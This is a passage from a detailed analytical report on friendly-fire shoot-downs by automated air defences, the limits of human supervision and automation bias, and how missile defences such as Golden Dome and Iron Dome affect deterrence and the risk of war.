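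Supporters of automation can cite this case, because software would not have reported a descent when its own data showed a climb. But whether it fired would have depended on its rules. The airliner would have been safe under a rule that exempted climbing aircraft with civilian codes, but software that fired at anything approaching from Bandar Abbas without a friendly military reply would have shot it down, perhaps sooner than the crew did.

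### Ukraine International Airlines 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation but left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

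Iran's accident investigators concluded in their final report, published in 2021, that the unit had moved during the night and the crew had not realigned its equipment. The unit was a Tor, a short-range system with its radar and missiles on one vehicle. This registration error made its directions wrong by more than 100 degrees. An error of 100 degrees puts an aircraft 10 km away about 15 km from its true position. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the operator it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west.

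The operator reported the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Under the rules, the operator then had no permission to fire, but nothing in the launcher prevented it. The operator fired a missile, saw the target still flying, and launched another about half a minute after the first.

Much of this account relies on Iran's own statements. In 2021, a forensic team appointed by the Canadian government found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it said Iran had not supplied the evidence to support its explanation. Independent investigators have not been able to examine the launcher or question its crew. It is also unclear why this flight became a target when other airliners had left the same airport that morning.

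A fully automatic launcher with the same misalignment would have calculated the same false course and might have fired before anyone could ask for confirmation. A launcher that stayed locked until the command centre replied would have saved the airliner, but it would be useless against a real attack if the enemy cut its communications.

### The USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected before it was hit. The missile fired at the other jet passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation.

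Several means of identifying aircraft failed together. The ship's IFF system was not working, and the crew on duty did not know. Link 16, the network that reports the positions of friendly aircraft, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening (Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025)). The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the ship was also changing its watch at about that time.

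The team in the ship's operations room believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired such missiles and drones at the carrier's group, sooner than the crew had expected.

Investigators mostly blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They judged that the information available to the captain, taken as a whole, did not support it. They also faulted crew members for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

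The mistake continued after the first signs of trouble. Air Force Times reports that a lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire. The *Gettysburg* had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The power to stop firing is of little use if the people who notice a mistake cannot quickly reach those who are firing.

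The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to insufficient joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a doubtful decision. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and the Navy had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. The cruiser had also taken no part in planning that night's air strikes, so its crew did not properly understand when and how the jets would return.

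But the summary leaves out the broken equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it lists faults in the IFF system and the radar aircraft. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. By late 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. A better trained crew might have noticed the failure, but a working IFF system would probably have identified the jets without the crew's help.

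The Navy redacted much of the investigation. The public accounts do not establish how Aegis ranked the tracks or whether it recommended the shots, so it is impossible to tell whether automatic mode would also have fired.

### The ground and ship cases compared

| Case | What the sensors showed | What the machine concluded | What the person did | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
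| Tornado, 2003 | A descending aircraft that did not answer IFF | An anti-radiation missile was heading for the battery | Approved the shot within about a minute | A working IFF reply or narrower missile criteria |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference or the jet itself (accounts differ) | A ballistic missile was about to hit a battery | Ordered launchers to ready without meaning to fire | A separate order to fire, with time to check the target's speed |
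| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | Recorded the height and code correctly | Believed reports of a descending fighter and fired | A clear display of altitude, or a call to the *Sides* |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | A real aircraft in the wrong direction | The aircraft was approaching Tehran | Fired without permission | An alignment check, closed airspace or a locked launcher |
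| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Returning jets without a usable IFF reply | The aircraft were "unknown" | Took them for cruise missiles and fired | Working IFF, or a crew that knew it had failed |

The last column involves some guesswork. A separate order to fire might not have saved White's F/A-18, for example, because the crew also believed that a missile was about to hit them. The other battery held fire after checking the flight data, so the extra time may have mattered more than the extra order.

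Full automation would have had a clear chance of doing better only in the case of Iran Air 655, where people misread or misheard correct data. In the Tornado case, the software had already misclassified the aircraft. An automatic weapon would have had the same alignment error as the misaligned Tor, and an automatic system on the *Gettysburg* would have lacked the same IFF replies. Requiring a person's approval did not prevent these shots either. The most useful safeguards would have added independent evidence, such as a second code, another ship's judgement or a measurement of the target's speed.

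### Fighters that shot at friendly fighters

Air-to-air mistakes need separate treatment because a fighter has different radar and procedures from a missile battery, and its pilot can often fly closer to look at the target.

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missile batteries or fighters. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18.

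The physical evidence fits that explanation. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested the jets were hit from behind, probably by a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead. Videos appear to show one of the jets falling without its two vertical tail fins. The *Wall Street Journal*'s sources said that a single Kuwaiti fighter had shot down all three, but this remains uncorroborated (Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). If that account is true, one person's mistaken belief led to three losses, and people as well as software can repeat an error.

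In June, men whom Iranian state television presented as fighter pilots claimed to have caused the confusion by bombing an American base in Kuwait from very low altitude. Iran has an interest in taking credit. It is still not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF on, whether the Kuwaiti pilot challenged them, or what ground controllers had told the pilot.

Even less is known about the American F-16 that crashed off Oman on 4 December 2026. US Central Command's preliminary assessment was that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*), but it is unclear whether they hit it. The command's statement does not identify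 the aircraft that fired or explain how the target was chosen, and the investigation is still open. The pilot survived in good condition.

### Can anyone compare the error rates?

The best-known figure is for the Patriot system, where Hawley calculates that two of 11 engagements in Iraq, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The same two losses amount to one for every 20,500 friendly sorties. Both rates are correct, but Patriot looks fairly safe only when the losses are measured against sorties.

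The Tornado and F/A-18 shoot-downs don't give an error rate for machines alone, because people approved the shot at the Tornado and ordered the launchers to ready before the F/A-18 was hit. The *Gettysburg*'s record is not purely human either, because the captain depended on computers and on IFF equipment that had failed.

A fair comparison between the two would also need the same denominator. It would need the number of friendly flights within range of each weapon, and how many of them had working IFF. Patriot's 18% is a share of the 11 shots by Patriot batteries. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Dividing the two friendly jets that the *Gettysburg* fired at by 200 gives 1%, but the 200 are enemy attacks on the whole fleet.

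Investigations also leave out most of the times when somebody prevented a mistake. Before the invasion of Iraq, Riggs's television crew was in a Patriot command post when its displays showed an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of the manufacturer burst in and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. No official count of shoot-downs would include this case. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces would hear of a crew that hesitated and let an attacker through, or of an automatic system that correctly ignored thousands of airliners.

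Even with perfect records, settling the question would take a long time. Suppose one arrangement shoots down a friendly aircraft once in 20,500 sorties, as in the 2003 Iraq war, and another does so half as often. Researchers would need about a million friendly sorties under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly 25 wars the size of the Iraq war for each arrangement.

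Researchers could learn more by testing software and trained crews on the same recorded tracks, with the interference, missing IFF replies and false labels that misled real crews. These tests need recordings from combat, which are not always available. According to Riggs, none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down White's F/A-18 was working.

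## How well people supervise automated weapons

The value of a human supervisor in automated air defence depends largely on how many of the system's wrong shots that person would stop. Supervisors fail mainly by missing something after a long quiet period, accepting wrong advice from the machine, or losing the skill to take over from it. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not prevent another.

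### Quiet watches, wrong advice and lost skills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, where the US Army trained its air defence crews. In an email about Patriot that year, he asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the crews' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

People who watch for rare signals usually start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Staying alert takes effort, and someone who has seen nothing unusual for weeks does not expect anything unusual now. Reliable software makes this worse because its errors are rare. If it mislabels one track in 1,000 and an operator checks 20 tracks per shift, the operator sees an error about once every 50 shifts. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect constant vigilance from anyone who monitors such a system.

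Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, as a shortcut instead of checking the evidence sufficiently. An operator may never open the display that contradicts the machine's label, may look at it without taking it in, or may notice the contradiction and explain it away. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

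Even alert and sceptical operators can fail if they are out of practice. People who rarely identify aircraft or choose targets by hand get worse at it, just as airline pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls get worse at flying by hand. An operator who has not been following the battle also has to work out what is happening before acting, which may take longer than the few seconds available when a fast missile is approaching.

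### What it takes to stop a wrong shot

A supervisor needs information that does not come from the same faulty track, time to look at it, the competence to understand it, and the authority and means to stop the shot. If any of these is missing, the wrong shot goes ahead:

share of wrong shots stopped = information × time × competence × authority

Each term is the chance that the supervisor has that item, given that they have the earlier ones. With invented values of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the supervisor stops 25% of wrong shots. Raising authority from 90% to 100% increases this only to 28%, but raising information from 50% to 100% increases it to 50%. In this example, a second source of information would help much more than a veto button, although a veto button is easy to install.

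### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing and tail shapes. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

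In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI program and could change their answer. The researchers described the program as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was correct, so about half was wrong.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

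The curve is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because it also includes participants who switched to a correct answer. Participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, getting an average of 2.65 right when guessing would have given 2.5. Taking advice can be reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

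| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimate allows for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. These figures may still understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because it could only mislead people whose first answer was right. If first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong AI advice changed the minds of roughly 11% of the cadets who were right at first and 35% of the members of the public who were.

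Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably far too high, because only about half of the rounds offered correct advice and the count seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel, since fairly junior staff do the job of identifying aircraft with a decision aid. The cadets' results weaken that argument, but they do not show that military training made the difference, because the cadets took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

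Trained crews differ from both groups. They know their equipment much better, but they work for hours, sometimes under attack, and their software is rarely wrong. They also see tracks that the software has already labelled, whereas the participants had to give their own answer before receiving any advice. Disagreeing with the machine may therefore be harder for a crew. The experiments did not include long, quiet watches or test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

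In a laboratory task reported in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, participants selected enemy targets to engage, first for 50 trials without help and then for 50 with advice that was always right. In the next 200 trials the advice was wrong 20% of the time, and participants could check it. As the title indicates, people with a particular genetic variant were less prone to bias. People may therefore differ a good deal in how prone they are to bias, but errors this frequent give them far more practice at catching mistakes than a real weapon would.

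### Why Patriot crews were unprepared

Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot's automatic mode, in a working paper based on research into people and automation. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry into the 2003 shoot-downs later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

At Vane's request, Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory studied the causes in 2004. They read the inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions made years earlier, when the designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Hardly anyone had worked out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

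After the Gulf War of 1991, trust in Patriot's software grew faster than the evidence for it. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question", although it had misclassified aircraft in tests. The Army drilled crews in fixed routines and judged a crew ready for combat once it could complete them. An Army board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

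The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. According to Bode and Watts, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire at the British Tornado. The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than 10 seconds. A well-trained crew might have checked the track in a minute, but probably not in 10 seconds.

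Automatic mode also gave crews few chances to use whatever judgement they had, beyond setting the conditions beforehand and cancelling an engagement. Hawley calls these chances "decision leverage points". He argues that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if the crew is allowed to intervene.

### What the Army changed after 2003

Hawley's team recommended redesigning the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and training crews to be much more expert. Hawley wanted long, hands-on practice with difficult cases, so that operators would learn how the software works and when to doubt it. The Defense Science Board likewise called for confusing exercises with surprises.

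The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees how to question the software's labels. The Army also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion level, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage the decision alone. The centre was meant to give them a better view of the battle, but this would help only if it came quickly enough.

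The first test of these changes went badly. From late 2005, Hawley's team watched a unit prepare for a trial of new software called PDB-6. The soldiers completed the planned sessions but did not reach the required standard, and simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the trial. DOT&E found that PDB-6 increased some operators' workload and required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

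More than a decade later, DOT&E reported after tests in 2017 that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of three earlier software versions. Before those tests, according to DOT&E, there had been no money to fix the training, and managers had accepted the risk. Patriot nevertheless engaged all five test targets successfully, so successful test engagements can hide poor preparation for unusual cases. The 2017 software was meant to reduce false tracks and improve IFF, but DOT&E found new problems in how people and equipment worked together.

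Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training much longer and still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests, people repeated the old errors when events did not follow the script.

The biggest change may be that the Army has stopped using Patriot's automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) says it stopped because of past friendly fire, although the equipment still has the mode. If crews followed this practice in the war with Iran, they approved every shot in a campaign that used dozens of Patriot interceptors a day. That would be important evidence that crews can approve each shot against ballistic missiles, at least when the missiles do not all arrive at once, but it would not show how carefully they checked each target.

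### When approval becomes a brief veto

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence has often become nominal. As software takes over detection, identification and ranking, the operator becomes a monitor rather than a controller. Operators have too little to do for most of a shift, then suddenly too much in an emergency, and they have to judge the software's results without knowing how it reached them. Patriot uses more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage an air battle, according to work they cite.

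When operators have only a few seconds to decide, the easiest response is to accept what the software proposes. They can still refuse, but they have no practical way to check whether refusing would be right. Bode and Watts therefore describe the operator's role as both minimal and "impossibly complex". They think control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's choice and stop the attack.

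This argument is more convincing for fast missiles than for slow drones, which may leave operators time to check a target independently. Bode and Watts's detailed case studies also cover only shoot-downs that went wrong, so they cannot show how often operators succeed. In 2003, another Patriot crew reportedly checked the flight data and held fire on the same night that a neighbouring crew shot down an American jet.

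Armed forces could measure how much control crews really have over automated weapons by planting false tracks in exercises and counting how many the crews reject. They would also have to count the real attackers that the crews wrongly let through, since a crew that refused every shot would reject every false track.

### Testing the remedies

Better displays help if they give operators evidence the software did not use for its label, such as a neighbouring radar's separate measurement. Explaining the label may help less. Earlier research summarised by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs make people verify the output themselves, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A display could also ask for the operator's own judgement before showing the software's label, as the aircraft experiments did. That would take several seconds, which a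 crew facing drones can probably spare more easily than one facing a Mach 3 missile.

The experiments also show a danger in stating how reliable the software is. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as sensible trust, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so relying on it could not improve anyone's answers. A confidence figure on a real display is useful only if somebody has measured the software's accuracy in similar conditions.

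Selective alerts direct the operator to doubtful tracks. Suppose the software has labelled 100 tracks, five of them wrongly, and one operator has ten minutes to check them. Checking every track leaves six seconds for each, and the operator might catch 20% of the errors, or one of the five. If the software flags 15 tracks, the operator has 40 seconds for each and might catch 80% of the errors among them. If three of the five errors are in the flagged group, the operator catches 2.4 on average, but if only one is, the average falls to 0.8, which is worse than checking everything. Alerts are therefore least useful when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong label, as with the Tornado, which met all the criteria for a missile.

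Training crews on machine errors most directly addresses how rarely those errors occur. An instructor can put two false tracks into a 20-track exercise, so a crew sees as many in an hour as it might otherwise see in 100 shifts. But if every exercise contains false tracks, crews may learn to reject real warnings too. They need exercises in which accepting a false warning and rejecting a real one both have consequences, and some in which the software makes no errors. Instructors also cannot stage failures that nobody has thought of, which are often the ones where a person is most needed.

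Operators also need honest information about what their equipment can do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), a study of underwater threat detection, notes that armed forces often introduce automation with little input from its users and that these users then learn little about its capabilities.

Another argument is that people exercise control before the battle, when they choose the area, the kinds of target and the conditions for firing. Bode and Watts answer that these limits can fail and that the control people have when they use the weapon matters most. The Tornado case supports both sides. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles, set beforehand, might well have saved the aircraft without any action by the battery crew. But nobody had narrowed them, and once the Tornado appeared on the screen, only the crew could correct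 that mistake.

### Why poor supervision can support either side

Supporters of full automation can argue that an ineffective human supervisor should be removed. Experiments on face recognition give this argument some support. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes five experiments by Carragher and Hancock in which people judged whether two images showed the same person. Participants did better with help from a program that was more than 90.5% accurate, but they never did as well as the program alone. They overruled correct decisions and failed to correct wrong ones.

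The same can happen with a weapon. A person improves on the software's firing recommendations only if

f × e > o × (1 − e)

A person supervising an automated weapon reduces errors only if they stop more wrong shots than correct ones. If 1% of recommended shots are wrong and the person stops half of those, they must block fewer than about 0.5% of the correct shots. If 10% are wrong and the person still stops half, the limit is about 5.6%. A supervisor who reduces errors with mediocre software can therefore add errors with very good software.

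This calculation treats both mistakes as equally serious. If a wrong shot does ten times as much harm as a missed attacker, the limit when 1% of recommendations are wrong rises from 0.5% to about 5%. Even a fairly error-prone supervisor may therefore be worth having near an airport.

Supporters of less automation accept the same poor results but point out that a supervisor's skill can change. People catch few errors partly because the job gives them too little information, practice and time. An operator who regularly identifies tracks by hand stays in practice and knows what is happening before a crisis begins. Software could still do the calculations and warn of hazards while the operator keeps a real role in identifying tracks.

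Hawley borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" from earlier work on automation to describe the present situation, in which the machines still need people at critical moments but the work leaves those people badly prepared to help. His advice depends on the threat. Against a mass of ballistic missiles, he thinks a crew that distrusts the software and intervenes too much can also cause the defence to fail. For ambiguous aircraft, he wants expert operators who have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software. A single battery may face both threats on the same day, so its crew would need to handle both well.

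## Whether automated air defence makes war more or less likely

Air defence could affect the risk of war in two ways. A crew or its software may shoot at the wrong aircraft, and the aircraft's owner may strike back. Even when air defence works as planned, a government that feels protected may act differently from one that does not. Either can occur without the other. A national missile shield could change what governments dare to do even if a person approved every shot, and a single gun in automatic mode could start a crisis without protecting any cities.

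### Deterrence by retaliation

Nuclear-armed states deter one another mainly by threatening to retaliate. The threat works if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage, and if the other side believes this. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) defines strategic stability as a relationship in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them.

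A missile defence can upset this relationship even if it could never stop a full attack. Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of a kill, and its rival has 1,000 warheads. If the rival launches them all, the interceptors destroy 180:

1,000 − 200 × 0.9 = 820 warheads arrive

Now suppose the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground. The rival retaliates with the remaining 100, and the defence can fire two interceptors at each:

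100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 warhead arrives

The rival may fear this even if it doubts that anyone is planning a first strike. During a crisis, its generals can compare launching now with waiting and losing 900 warheads. Without the defence, 1,000 warheads arrive if they launch now and 100 if they wait, and either number would devastate the target country. With the defence, 820 arrive if they launch now and one if they wait. That gives the rival a strong reason to launch early, perhaps on an uncertain warning.

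The result depends heavily on the assumptions, above all on how many warheads survive the first strike:

| What changes | Warheads that arrive in retaliation |
|---|---|
| Nothing (100 warheads survive) | 1 |
| 200 survive | 20 |
| 300 survive | 120 |
| 100 survive, and each interceptor has a 60% chance of a kill | 16 |
| 100 survive with 300 decoys that the defence cannot recognise | 55 |

Even in the best case, where each of the 100 warheads has a 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and one warhead can destroy the centre of a city. This calculation assumes that each interceptor's miss is independent of the others. If there is a 5% chance that a common fault makes every interceptor miss, the average number of warheads that get through rises from one to about six.

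Real defences are much weaker than this. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, which have hit their targets in only just over half of their tests. Russia has about 1,700 strategic warheads deployed, many of them on submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to destroy in a first strike. Golden Dome's first stage, due in 2028, will focus on defending against "decapitation" strikes on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The space-based interceptors that might threaten a larger arsenal have passed only ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027.

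Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, explain that a weak defence can still alarm a rival because new missiles take years to build, so governments plan for what a defence might become as well as what it can do now. A programme with a huge budget and the declared aim of stopping every kind of missile gives rivals reason to assume the worst. Secrecy adds to their alarm. The Pentagon refused to brief even the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that a shield that fully met the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, more than six times the programme's own estimate for a shorter period.

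### More warheads, decoys and new kinds of missile

The simplest response is to add warheads. In the example, if the rival ensures that 300 warheads survive instead of 100, 120 get through instead of one. To let only one through again, the defender would need about 820 interceptors instead of 200. Two interceptors per warhead would still let three through, so most warheads would need a third. Lamb and Grego point out that Russia could quickly load more warheads onto its existing missiles, and no legal limit has prevented this since the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

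Decoys are cheaper than warheads and can be hard to tell from them outside the atmosphere, where light and heavy objects follow the same path because there is no air to slow them. Glide vehicles fly below the altitudes at which some interceptors work, and a weapon that travels part of the way round the Earth in orbit can arrive from a direction the radars do not cover. A rival can also attack the satellites and computers the defence depends on.

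The United States and the Soviet Union limited defences to avoid an arms race. In 1972 the US Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2, together with an interim agreement that capped offensive missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's response to the withdrawal.

Supporters of Golden Dome doubt that American restraint would have made much difference. In CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton write that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that the Soviet Union put the first weapon in space in the 1960s. They think neither Russia nor China wants a balance that American restraint could preserve. They accept that both may develop weapons to defeat the shield, but compare this to the spread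 of tanks and stealth aircraft, which nobody considers a reason not to have built them.

China's expansion began before Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot have caused it, but it began long after the United States left the 1972 treaty, so the timing does not settle the argument. In a white paper of November 2025, China blamed the United States for blurring the line between missile defence and attack, and described work on getting missiles through defences, according to the Arms Control Association. China has other possible motives too, including a war over Taiwan and fear of precise non-nuclear strikes on its missile silos. The kinds of weapon Russia and China build are better evidence than the numbers. A country that simply wanted more nuclear weapons could build more ordinary missiles, which are simpler than glide vehicles, so defences have probably influenced which weapons the two countries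 build, whether or not they have affected how many.

Supporters and critics of Golden Dome cite the same weapons. In written testimony to the Senate, Guetlein, its director, listed Russia's Avangard glide vehicle and China's orbital bombardment test among the threats that make the shield necessary. Critics argue that earlier shields provoked the development of such weapons.

### What the governments say

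China and Russia's *Joint Statement on Global Strategic Stability* (2025) describes almost the same fear as the interceptor example. The two governments accused unnamed nuclear states of preparing for a first strike, after which those states' defences would repel "a radically weakened retaliatory strike". They called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" and objected to its support for destroying missiles before launch. Lamb and Grego note that the president's order calls for the ability to do this, so the programme includes a version of both halves of the example, though both are far below the scale the example requires.

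China's foreign ministry said later that month that it was "seriously concerned" and that the plan violated the principle of peaceful use of space, according to Air University's *PRC Response to Golden Dome* (2025). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder. He called the project "a sovereign matter" for the United States, Time reported, and said Russia would wait for details before judging its effect on the nuclear balance. By May 2026 the two governments were again jointly calling Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. They also called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START.

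American officials reply that Russia and China are the ones upsetting the balance. In *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, delivered to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the day after New START expired, DiNanno (2026) said that China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. DiNanno also accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit against satellites, and called for a new agreement covering all Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. The speech did not mention Golden Dome. Guetlein told senators that the shield would make enemies "question whether an attack could ever succeed".

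Neither statement answers the Russian and Chinese complaint directly. An enemy that doubts whether its attack would succeed will also doubt whether its retaliation would. The United States could reduce that fear by capping its interceptors or letting inspectors count them, but a cap would limit how far it could expand the shield if the threat grew. Gopalaswamy and Dant recount that the Secretary of the Air Force, Troy Meink, announced in September 2026 that the United States already had weapons in orbit for defending its forces, and his announcement is unlikely to have reassured Russia or China.

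### How a defence can prevent war

A defence can also deter by denial, which means convincing an attacker that an attack would fail. Suppose a small nuclear state threatens to fire five missiles. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of a kill, there is a 95% chance that all five missiles are stopped. The small state can no longer expect to blackmail its opponent with a handful of missiles. It would have to fire many more, which would make retaliation more certain.

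If deterrence fails, the defence saves lives and may give leaders time. Without a defence, a president who learns that five missiles are coming has to decide within minutes whether to strike back before they land. With a defence, the president can wait to see whether anything arrives and find out who fired. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* makes this argument, and Guetlein told senators that the shield would "expand decision space".

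A defence that can stop a small attack, such as 30 missiles from North Korea, can also stop a weakened retaliation, such as 30 missiles that China has left after a first strike. This helps to explain why a limited defence worries China more than it worries Russia. If 5% of China's 600 warheads survived a first strike, the United States would have 44 interceptors to stop 30 warheads. If 5% of Russia's 1,700 survived, there would be 85 to stop, and 41 would get through even if every interceptor destroyed one.

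Whether a defence makes war more likely also depends on whom it protects. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from attacking a neighbour but expects to lose 30 to retaliation. It does not attack. If a defence stops 80% of the retaliation, the expected loss falls to six and the attack becomes worthwhile. If the neighbour has the defence instead, the attack succeeds less often, so the expected gain falls while the loss from retaliation stays at 30. *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, a *Foreign Policy* article reposted by Space4Peace, suggests that a reliable defence can tempt its owner to escalate, but also that Russia might have hesitated to invade Ukraine in 2022 if Ukraine had had strong missile defences.

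### What Iron Dome did to the conflict with Gaza

Israel has used Iron Dome against rockets from Gaza since 2011, so its effect on behaviour is easier to study than that of a hypothetical shield. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles*, before Iron Dome Israel could respond to rocket fire only by escalating once ceasefires broke down. Israel invaded Gaza in January 2009, before it had the system. With Iron Dome, it ended an eight-day campaign in November 2012 without invading, but it did invade in July 2014. Three wars are too few to show what Iron Dome changed, particularly since tunnels from Gaza were a main reason for the 2014 invasion.

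Iron Dome's direct benefit in 2014 was fairly small. Research summarised in The National Interest's *Iron Dome* estimated that the system intercepted 59% to 75% of the rockets that threatened populated areas, and prevented three to six Israeli deaths and 120 to 250 injuries. Warnings and shelters already kept deaths low, so Iron Dome may have affected political pressure on the government more than the number of people killed.

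In *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024) estimated response curves for Israel and Gaza, which show how much damage each side does in return for the damage it has just suffered. They used daily United Nations security reports for 2007 to 2017 to identify 1,266 episodes of violence. A typical episode lasted a day or two and was followed by about eight quiet days. The average episode killed 0.9 people in Gaza and 0.02 in Israel.

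A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose each side's response is

damage done = 1 + 0.5 × damage suffered

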